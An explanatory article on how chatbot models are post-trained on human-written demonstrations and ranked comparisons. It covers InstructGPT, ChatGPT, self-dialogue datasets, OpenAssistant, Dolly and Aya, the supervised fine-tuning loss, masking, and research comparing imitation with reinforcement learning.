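# Human-written dialogue and instruction data in chatbot training: what demonstrations and comparisons can and cannot teach

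## Why does a language model need examples and rankings from people?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Predicting text is not enough to make a chatbot, so OpenAI used two kinds of data from paid workers to build ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. For the first kind, called demonstrations, people wrote the answers that the model should give, or both sides of a whole conversation. For the second, called comparisons, people ranked several answers that the model had produced. Developers still use versions of this recipe in 2026, although models now do part of the writing and judging. Anthropic, for example, has its model Claude write training conversations and responses and rank possible responses.

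### Tokens and pretraining

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about four characters long, or three-quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A program called a tokenizer splits the text. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Barolo also explains that, until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they process the word in chunks rather than letter by letter.

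Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, mostly web pages but also books, computer code, academic papers and encyclopedias. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the research institute AI2, at 5.93 trillion tokens, which would be more than four trillion words of English. At each point in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to make that token a little more probable. To generate text, the model uses the same kind of prediction to produce a token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text,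 as Türkoğlu (2026) describes in *Large Language Models*.

Learning to predict text can produce useful abilities because good prediction requires them, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, explains. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, a system has to do the multiplication to reliably predict the rest. Predicting chess games requires the rules of chess, and predicting stories requires some model of the people in them. The essay includes a sample story from a version of Claude that had only been pretrained, in which a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. In the completed text, he writes her a lukewarm reference.

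A model at this point is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards and turns the base model into an assistant.

### The frog in ancient Greece

A base model continues whatever text it receives. If the text ends in a request, an answer is only one possible continuation, and often not the most probable one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner, InstructGPT, compares two models' responses to the same instruction. The instruction, in French, was to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, produced three more writing assignments in French instead of a story. One was to write about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT,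 which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons, wrote a story in which the frog jumps into a time machine and comes out in the ancient city.

GPT-3's output is quite a sensible prediction of what comes next. A line like "Write a short story about a frog" could easily come from a teacher's worksheet, where the next line would be another exercise. When the researchers pasted in a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 also continued the text, producing four multiple-choice options and nothing more, as though the question came from an exam. InstructGPT replied in sentences, though its answer was not quite correct.

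Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts for these examples to illustrate the point, although they did not pick among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time, and that it can manage such tasks when the user words the prompt more carefully. So the base model could tell a story or read a program, but it did not consistently treat a request as something to fulfil. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A bigger model gets better at predicting tokens, but they note that this does not in itself make it better at following instructions that way.

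GPT-3 is also an old model, from a time when base models and assistants differed more. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage between the main run of pretraining and post-training. About 1.1 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens are synthetic instruction data, meaning requests with model-written answers. A base model trained on such data would presumably answer the frog request more often than GPT-3 did.

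### A conversation as one text

One simple remedy is to change the prompt and leave the base model as it is. The prompt becomes a transcript of a dialogue between a human and a helpful assistant, which contains the user's request and ends where the assistant is about to reply. The model is still only predicting text, but the most probable continuation is now a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version in which researchers put fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's question.

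Post-training keeps this layout and makes it stricter. A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Every message begins with a special start token, followed by the name of a role, such as user or assistant. Another special token separates this header from the text of the message, and a last one marks the end. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The input is the user's message in this format, followed by another start token and the word "assistant". The model then generates the assistant's turn, which consists of some working that the user does not normally see, the answer "2 + 2 = 4", and a token that signals the surrounding software to stop.

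If the user asks a second question, the software adds it to the end of the same text, usually removes the model's earlier reasoning, and opens a new assistant turn. The chatbot can refer back to something from ten minutes earlier because the earlier messages are part of the text it is continuing. A training example has the same form, except that the assistant's turn already contains a reply, which the model learns to predict.

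Because the model fills in the lines of one speaker, Marks and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a story that the model is writing. They describe post-training as refining this character, often called the Assistant persona. They say they do not know how complete this account is. The distinction between the network and the speaker whose lines it produces is still useful because demonstrations and comparisons are both about what that speaker should say.

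### One prompt, two kinds of data

Suppose a user writes: "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Have I killed it?" (The example is invented.)

To make a demonstration, a developer shows this prompt to a trainer, a person whose job is to write good answers. The trainer might write: "Almost certainly not. The smell is acetone, and it usually means the starter has run out of food. Pour most of it away, feed the rest with equal weights of flour and water, and repeat twice a day until the smell goes. If you see mould or pink streaks, throw it out." The prompt and answer together are the demonstration. It gives the model the exact wording of a complete reply to learn from, perhaps including words the model would not have produced unaided.

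For a comparison, the model, not a person, writes two answers. The first reads: "It's probably fine. Starters often smell like that when they're hungry, so feed it twice a day and see if it improves." The second is longer and sounds more expert. It attributes the smell to harmful bacteria and tells the user to discard the starter and sterilise the jar. A rater reads both and picks the first. The prompt, both answers and the rater's choice go into the data.

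A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. A rater who bakes and spotted the error about bacteria would leave the same record as one who knows nothing about sourdough and liked the friendlier tone. The preferred answer may also be bad, because the rater can only choose from what the model has produced. Demonstrations can teach mistakes too. If the trainer is wrong about acetone, the model gets the mistake as an example to follow. Still, choosing between answers takes less work than writing one, and comparisons deal with the model's own output, including mistakes that no trainer would think of writing down.

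### The three steps

Ouyang and colleagues combined the two kinds of data in an order that became the standard outline. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model trains further on demonstrations and learns to predict the trainers' answers. In the second step, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to each of many prompts, raters rank them, and the researchers train a separate network, the reward model, on the rankings. The reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and the score should be higher for answers that raters would prefer. The third step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback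 (RLHF). Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new rankings on the improved model's answers. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in the same way, and the main difference was that its trainers wrote full conversations.

InstructGPT needed little data from people. Its demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and its rankings about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which nobody had to label because the reward model did the scoring. The training also took far less computation than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI concluded that a procedure using under 2% of the computation and data of pretraining has limited room to teach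 new abilities, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" those that GPT-3 already had. Olmo 3 has a similar imbalance, with 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the whole family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

Current models mostly keep this outline, with variations. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still puts supervised fine-tuning first, and uses it to teach conversation and instruction following along with mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training and lists the later stages. OLMo 2 went from supervised fine-tuning to direct preference optimization, which, as Türkoğlu explains, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Apertus 1.5, another open model, had reinforcement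 learning before the preference stage. One experimental line of OLMo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This suggests that demonstrations are not necessary for every purpose, especially where a program can check the answer. No program can do that for the sourdough question, so a developer needs some other source of judgement.

### What can such data instil?

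Some traits are easy to demonstrate and judge. A trainer can show that a question should get an answer instead of more questions, and a rater can easily tell which of two replies is clearer or more polite. A model will very likely learn these traits from thousands of examples. Truth is harder to judge, because the rater has to know the facts already or look them up. The reward model also learns the raters' tastes. If they tend to prefer long, confident answers, it will learn to score such answers highly, whatever the developer intended. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their paid workers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

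A model may also face situations that no trainer or rater ever saw. One that has learned to be courteous and careful when answering questions about bread may later work inside a company's computer systems, with access to passwords and nobody monitoring it. The demonstration and comparison above don't show what it should do there. Experiments are needed to find out whether good conduct carries over from one setting to the other and, more broadly, which traits people can give a model by writing answers and ranking them.

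## Who wrote the conversations, and how?

What a demonstration can teach depends partly on who wrote it and what they knew at the time. The cheapest arrangement is to have one person write both sides of a conversation, which researchers were doing years before ChatGPT.

### One writer, two speakers

In 2017 a team at the University of Edinburgh was building Edina, an entry for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for chatbots that can talk about everyday topics. The team needed examples of casual conversation about films, music and sport. It first paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them chat. Krause, Damonte and colleagues (2017) explain in *Edina* that this was slow because two workers had to be online at the same time. The team switched to asking a single worker to write both sides of a conversation, and called the result a self-dialogue.

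The main version of the task gave the worker a topic and 20 empty text boxes, and paid 70 to 80 cents. Krause and colleagues kept the instructions short so that the dialogue would sound natural. They were struck by how readily people writing both sides of a conversation gave the two speakers different tastes. In one self-dialogue about films, the second speaker's favourite is the cartoon *Beauty and the Beast*. The first prefers *The Sound of Music*, and the second admits to never getting into musicals.

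2,717 workers wrote 24,283 self-dialogues for $17,947.54, or about 74 cents each. The team rejected only 145 of the dialogues. Edina used the text more simply than later chatbots would. For almost half of its replies, it searched the self-dialogues for a line resembling what the user had just said and returned the line that came next. A neural network trained on conversational text supplied another fifth.

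A follow-up by Fainberg, Krause and colleagues (2018), *Talking to myself*, compared the self-dialogues with 618 chats between pairs of workers. The median time was 14.9 minutes for a two-person chat and 6.5 minutes for a self-dialogue. Much of the difference was time spent waiting for replies, which took 37 seconds on average. Each worker in a pair had to send 15 messages for 70 cents, or less than $3 an hour at the median time, and many gave up. About 32% of the two-person chats stayed incomplete, and in another 35% one worker disconnected and the other made up the rest alone, as instructed, so only a third had two people from start to finish.

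Fainberg and colleagues report that self-dialogues halved the cost of a conversation, because they paid one worker instead of two. The saving per message was smaller because two-person chats were longer. A message cost up to 4 cents in a self-dialogue and a little under 5 cents in a two-person chat. They also found the self-dialogues more coherent and engaging, but they based this on their own reading of the texts, and dropouts had spoiled many of the two-person chats. The comparison is therefore better evidence that live chats are hard to run on Mechanical Turk than that people write better conversations alone.

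### When the writer already knows the answer

Fainberg and colleagues list the many clarifications that one speaker needed from the other as one of the faults of the two-person chats. In one sample, fans of two American football teams, the Steelers and the Packers, argue about titles. The Steelers fan says that no other team has six, and the Packers fan claims 13. The Steelers fan answers that the Packers have played for the title 13 times and won only four. The Steelers fan is counting only Super Bowls, while the Packers fan is including earlier championships. The Steelers fan looks this up and concedes.

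Krause and colleagues preferred data for Edina in which both speakers were equally expert, because misunderstandings that take several turns to clear up would have required a more complex program. But an assistant that answers questions has to deal with such misunderstandings all the time. Users get facts wrong, leave out something essential or use a word in an unexpected sense. Someone who writes both sides of a conversation knows what the user means, so the assistant never has to find out, except in misunderstandings the writer thinks to invent.

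Google's *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) contains 13,215 dialogues in which a user gets an assistant to run one of six errands, such as ordering a pizza or buying cinema tickets. Two people took part in 5,507 of them. The user talked aloud to what the instructions called a digital assistant, while a trained worker typed the replies and a computer voice read them out. The other 7,708 are self-dialogues, in which one worker wrote both sides. For the cinema errand, the worker first looked up the theatre, showtimes and prices online, then wrote a phone call in which an assistant provides them.

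In one spoken sample, the user names the wrong cinema, corrects it, and then has to spell "Neshaminy" for the assistant. In a written one, the user asks to see *Shazam!* at "either 4 or 6 pm", and the assistant replies that the 4:10 and 6:10 showings have sold out. The request probably fits the timetable so closely because one worker wrote both sides. That worker had instructions to include trouble with tickets and did so convincingly. The second film is sold out too, and the user gives up on the evening. Byrne and colleagues found workers quite good at inventing such problems, but they say the written dialogues could not recreate the hesitation and more tangled errors of two people talking. A self-dialogue did, however, cost only about a sixth as much as a spoken one.

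By one measure, the self-dialogues were less repetitive than the spoken conversations. Byrne and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 conversations of each kind and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 16.3 for the self-dialogues and 6.4 for the spoken conversations, and they take the higher figure as a sign of variety. But part of the gap may exist because a pool of trained staff produced all the assistant's lines in the spoken conversations, and people who do the same job every day tend to settle into the same phrases.

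### Fourteen conversations in a prompt

A much smaller set of invented conversations came from Anthropic. Two researchers there wrote fourteen conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total, for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They wrote them ad hoc, before they had any tests to optimise for. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate.

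The researchers used this text mainly as the kind of prompt described earlier, which leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. They illustrate the difference from fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not initially assign 64 a high probability, although it picks up the pattern if the counting resumes. The prompt provides evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing, while fine-tuning changes how likely the model treats different documents as being in general. Askell and colleagues also tried a method between the two, called context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it would with it.

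Prompting with fourteen sample conversations seemed to work better than prompting with one, judging by the preferences of the contractors who tried the models. None of the fourteen shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. Presumably the base model had already learned from its pretraining text how a polite and careful character would react.

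Askell and colleagues were less hopeful about honesty. A model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may also imitate claims that are false for a language model, such as that it can book a flight. This is a risk because the assistant in the conversations is imaginary. The writer can make it sound modest and well informed, but may not know what the real model can do.

### Both sides of ChatGPT

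In its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI says its trainers wrote demonstration conversations by playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while composing the replies, so these demonstrations were not purely human writing. A trainer could correct a suggestion, borrow a phrase from it or perhaps leave most of it unchanged. OpenAI does not say how often each happened.

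OpenAI then mixed these dialogues with InstructGPT's data, which it had converted into dialogue format. An instruction and its answer easily fit this format as a two-message conversation.

For the comparisons, trainers instead chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. Because trainers no longer controlled what the assistant said, the rankings could cover the model's own misunderstandings and errors.

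OpenAI's announcement omits the number of trainers and conversations, as well as the instructions the trainers followed. The InstructGPT paper is much more detailed, and OpenAI also used the paper's data to train ChatGPT.

### InstructGPT and its prompts

To collect demonstrations, OpenAI first needed prompts for trainers to answer. Customers had sent plenty of text to GPT-3, but few of them wrote plain instructions, because the model did not reliably follow them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked the trainers to write the first prompts themselves, in three ways.

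For a "plain" prompt, the trainer made up any task, aiming for a wide variety. A "few-shot" prompt was an instruction with several worked examples, such as an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet, followed by several tweets, each labeled "positive" or "negative". A "user-based" prompt was based on one of the uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service. To protect the applicants, a separate worker first rewrote their plans as vague, general tasks.

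OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it as a test version in early 2021. Customers could now give a model instructions, and they began to write them. For the rest of the project, most prompts came from customers who used the model in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

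| Training data | Prompts by trainers | Prompts by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Trainers wrote almost nine-tenths of the prompts for demonstrations, while customers supplied most of the prompts for rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. The total for demonstrations makes the writing effort look bigger than it was, because researchers could turn a few-shot prompt with five worked examples into five training examples. Each used a different answer as the one to predict and left the other four in the prompt.

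Many of the InstructGPT demonstrations were also very short. Half the answers to the trainers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer (about 14 words), and the average was 38 tokens. Answers to customers' prompts were longer, averaging 88 tokens.

Using customers' prompts also meant that one person asked and another answered. Trainers sorted these prompts and classed almost 46% as requests to generate text, about 12% as open questions and 8% as chat. To illustrate the first type, the researchers wrote a realistic request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Although the customers' requests were real, trainers could not ask the customers what they meant. They had to imagine what each one wanted from the prompt alone, and could skip a prompt that was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer's guess may differ from what the customer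 meant.

### Forty contractors and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

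The researchers set no strict pass mark, but they looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also favours people who already judge answers as the researchers do, which bears on whose tastes the model learns.

The written instructions changed during the project. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues published comes from the final evaluation, when contractors judged the finished models. Under these instructions, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and examples explain each word. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise and not just say the reason is unclear. A reply to somebody's email should not include an invented prior engagement for the sender, but an email to Socrates can include any invented context it needs.

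When these aims conflicted, the instructions usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Contractors were to make an exception for an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

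When contractors produced the training data, however, helpfulness came first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the other order would have forced them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. Contractors therefore taught and graded the model under different priorities. A reader could easily mistake the published excerpt for the rules behind the training data and get the most important rule, the order of priorities, backwards.

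No set of instructions covers every prompt, so the researchers also answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Their decisions there could shape many later answers without appearing in the published excerpt.

### Volunteers and message trees

Companies have usually kept this kind of data private. The largest early attempt at a public dataset was OpenAssistant, for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages on a website. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, released 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, with 461,292 quality ratings.

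Volunteers wrote individual messages rather than whole conversations. One person wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies to it as the assistant, and others continued from those replies as the user. These messages form a tree, in which any path down from the opening prompt is a possible conversation. Volunteers also ranked the competing replies, so the same tree contains both demonstrations and comparisons. Because each job was small, a volunteer who left did not ruin a conversation, whereas dropouts on Mechanical Turk had. Writing opening prompts was the most popular job, and of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain just a prompt and only 10,968 are complete.

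The guidelines list what a volunteer playing the assistant should and should not do. Some of the rules concern manners and style:

- Stay polite, even to a rude user.
- Ask for clarification if the request is unclear.
- Keep replies concise and explain technical terms.

Other rules concern what the assistant can claim to know. Volunteers should present only information that credible sources support, and warn users about the risks of relying on a language model for medical or legal advice. If a user wants an opinion, the assistant should give at least two common viewpoints without adopting either. A rule against supplying facts that a model could not have, such as today's weather, directly addresses the problem of a writer who knows more than the model.

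The rules for people playing the user are just as important to the training data. These volunteers should make realistic and varied requests, but may not make ones the assistant would have to refuse. So even if they follow the rules perfectly, the data will contain few plain refusals.

The organisers also barred volunteers from pasting in text from other sources, including ChatGPT. Moderators banned people they caught doing so, and the organisers searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues admit that some machine-written text probably got through. They also deliberately included 8,576 synthetic messages.

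Unlike OpenAI's raters, OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers that people had written. Reinforcement learning then brought smaller and less consistent gains than Ouyang and colleagues had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that ranking human-written answers was part of the reason, since the rankings did not cover their own model's mistakes, but they had not yet tested this.

### Employees, annotators and speakers of 65 languages

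Databricks, a software company, asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries, creative prose and other useful text, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The resulting dataset, Dolly 15k, has about 15,000 records, and anyone can use it commercially. Databricks took the dataset's categories, including brainstorming, classification and summarisation, from the InstructGPT paper.

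For tasks that needed a source text, employees could copy a passage from Wikipedia. One record pairs a passage about the South African rugby player Kyle Van Zyl with a question about whom he was playing against when he scored 36 of "hisa teams 61 points". The answer, taken from the passage, is Boland's under-21 team. Databricks warns of typos, like the one in this question, and of factual errors. Partway through, employees could also answer colleagues' questions if they reworded them and chose ones they could answer correctly. Some of Dolly's questions therefore came from someone other than the person who answered them, but the rule also discouraged employees from choosing questions they would have had to answer with "I don't know".

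No Robots, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2023, has 10,000 demonstrations by skilled paid annotators and also follows InstructGPT's categories. The Aya dataset, which the research lab Cohere For AI released in 2024, has about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries worked on it, writing in languages they spoke fluently. They could write a pair from scratch or correct an existing one, so a person checked every example but did not necessarily write it.

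## What does training on a demonstration do to the model?

A demonstration enters training as a string of tokens for the model to predict, regardless of who wrote it. Supervised fine-tuning calculates the same loss as pretraining, but usually on only part of each example.

### The loss

For each demonstration, the training program computes a number called the loss. The more probable the model finds the trainer's answer, the smaller the loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is:

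L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), added up over t = 1, …, n

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y₁ to yₙ are the n tokens of the trainer's answer. p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the t-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for all the answer's tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign keeps the loss from being negative.

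In the sourdough demonstration, the trainer wrote "The smell is acetone". Suppose the model gives "acetone" a probability of 0.02 after "The smell is". The loss for that token is −log 0.02, or 3.91 (using natural logarithms). The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, the probability might be 0.60 and the loss 0.51. The loss would be zero if the probability reached 1. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, the combined probability of the alternatives to "acetone" has fallen by 0.58.

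The model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so a training step that makes "acetone" more probable here also changes, usually very slightly, what the model writes about tax returns. Training on some answers can therefore improve answers to questions that nobody demonstrated, but it can also damage abilities the model already had.

### Leaving out the user's turns

The formula counts only the tokens of the answer. For longer conversations, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's loss by 1 if it belongs to an assistant turn and by 0 if it doesn't, which researchers call masking. So when a trainer has written both sides of a conversation, the user's half serves only as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking, which are that the model should learn to write replies rather than predict questions, and that it might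 otherwise memorise prompts.

The evidence for masking is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shi and colleagues trained models with and without the prompt in the loss. On one dataset with long prompts and short answers, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to an older model's 4.4% of the time without the prompt in the loss and 9.8% with it. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the share hardly changed (33.1% without, 32.9% with). Shi and colleagues think a model overfits quickly when it learns only from short answers, and that training it to predict the prompts as well slows this down. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, also found that a small weight on prompt tokens helped when answers were short.

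The largest test is by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They fine-tuned 525 models, trying 35 combinations of prompt and answer weights on each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. Ordinary masking never had the best average score, though any one of 35 settings would seldom come first. The best setting beat masking by 6.55% on average, but they picked it after seeing the scores, and the gain was under 3% in more than half of the pairings. Surprisingly, models trained only on the prompts, with the answers left out of the loss, often followed instructions better than the base model did. Perhaps predicting requests is enough to shift a model towards the kind of text in which requests get answers.

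### When trainers disagree

Suppose 100 trainers answer the prompt "How should I learn the guitar?" Seventy give advice straight away, and thirty first ask what music the user likes. (The example is invented.) If the model gives advice straight away with probability p, its average loss on this choice is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p):

| Probability of giving advice straight away | Average loss |
|---|---|
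| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest when the probability of giving advice is exactly 0.70, so training pushes the model to give advice in 70% of conversations and ask a question in the other 30%, regardless of which reply is better. It does not teach the model to always use the majority's approach or to combine advice and a question in one reply.

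In general, the expected loss is the sum of two quantities (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025, *Retaining by Doing*). The first is the KL divergence between the writers' distribution of answers and the model's, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The second is the entropy of the writers' answers, which measures how much they vary and which training cannot change. In the guitar example the entropy is 0.611, so a model that imitated the writers perfectly would still have that much loss.

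Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, point out that the loss encourages a model to give some probability to every demonstration, even the poor ones. If three trainers in ten bluff when they don't know an answer, a model that imitates them perfectly will bluff three times in ten. A developer can make the software always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, and Stiennon and colleagues did so in their final tests because it gave better summaries. But this favours the most common habit, which may not be the best. The model can also learn how trainers' behaviour varies with the prompt, for example if they ask questions mainly when a request is vague.

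### Sixteen passes over the data

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on its demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data. The model was overfitting after one epoch, as measured by its loss on demonstrations kept out of training (the validation loss). More epochs still improved its scores from the reward model and its ratings from people, so the researchers continued training past the point where they would normally stop, and used the reward score to choose the final version.

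The two results are compatible because the validation loss depends on the exact words one trainer wrote. Suppose a trainer's answer begins with "Almost", and the model's probability for that word falls from 0.10 to 0.01 over the later epochs because "No" has become more likely. The loss for the token doubles, from 2.30 to 4.61, even though the user gets an equally good answer. Raters judge the text the model produces, and many different texts can be good. The loss is useful for adjusting the parameters, but InstructGPT's training shows that it can be a poor guide to which of two models behaves better.

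Repetition also helped in newer experiments with very different data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on another model's long solutions to maths problems. With the same number of parameter updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, in larger batches, did better still. But sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate (the size of each update) lowered scores on most tests, including maths.

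### What the loss leaves out

The sourdough answer ends by telling the user to throw the starter out if there is mould. Replacing "throw it out" with "stir it in" could make someone ill, while "bin it" would be harmless. The loss doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the trainer's own words. Stiennon and colleagues raised the same objection, that an invented fact and an unexpected synonym count alike. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, arguing that easy, common words outweigh the few tokens that correct reasoning depends on. That is probably too strong, since a token with a probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. More serious competition comes from places where the trainer could have phrased something in five ways, because no amount of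 training will make that choice predictable.

Demonstrations also contain no bad answers marked as bad. Making "acetone" more probable makes other words less probable, but the data doesn't mark "bleach" as a worse mistake than "alcohol". A trainer can't add a terrible answer as a warning either, because this loss would make it more probable.

The writer's skill limits what a demonstration can show. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Raters preferred one such model's summaries to the users' own only 43% of the time. A model a tenth of its size, which had also trained on comparisons, reached 61%. Reddit users aren't professional summarisers, so better writers would have raised the standard, but the loss would still have rewarded matching them and not surpassing them. (A trainer who knows more or less than the model causes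 a separate problem, with truthfulness.)

The remaining problem, usually called exposure bias, is a mismatch between training and use. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from what the trainer wrote before it. If it favours "ammonia" where the trainer wrote "acetone", its next prediction still starts from "acetone". With a real user, it has to continue from "ammonia". *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured exposure bias in models that handle both images and text, using a student model trained to imitate a teacher. The student's predictions differed more from the teacher's when it continued its own text than when it continued the reference text, and the accumulated gap grew with length.

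Whether a model trained this way learns to recover from an error depends on what the demonstrations contain. Shen and colleagues conclude that it never does, but when Ren and colleagues trained on long solutions with false starts and checks left in, the models' correct answers came to include more checking of their own work. A trainer's polished answer about sourdough has no false starts to learn from. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the learner acts and an expert then supplies the right next step from wherever it has ended up. For a chatbot, trainers would continue the model's half-finished and partly mistaken answers.

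### Imitation or reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and can make bad ones less likely. Since 2025, researchers have argued about how much difference this makes, mostly using tasks where a program can check the answer.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect a model's performance when the rules of a task change. In one task, a model learned to follow directions through city streets using compass terms such as "northeast", then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The starting model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, chose the correct move 80.8% of the time under the new rule. More reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while more supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. A card game with changed card values gave smaller differences in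 the same direction. Chu and colleagues still needed supervised fine-tuning first, because their base model rambled so much that the scoring program could not find an answer to reward.

A fall to 1.3% is extreme enough to suggest something odd about the test, and Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions renamed the commands, success fell to zero. But when they scored the answers as though the old names still applied, one model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but it ignored the instruction that named the commands, which had never varied during training. They then gave the commands random names in each training example and explained them in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar names rose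 to between 84% and 92%. Harder puzzles required demonstrations with the reasoning written out.

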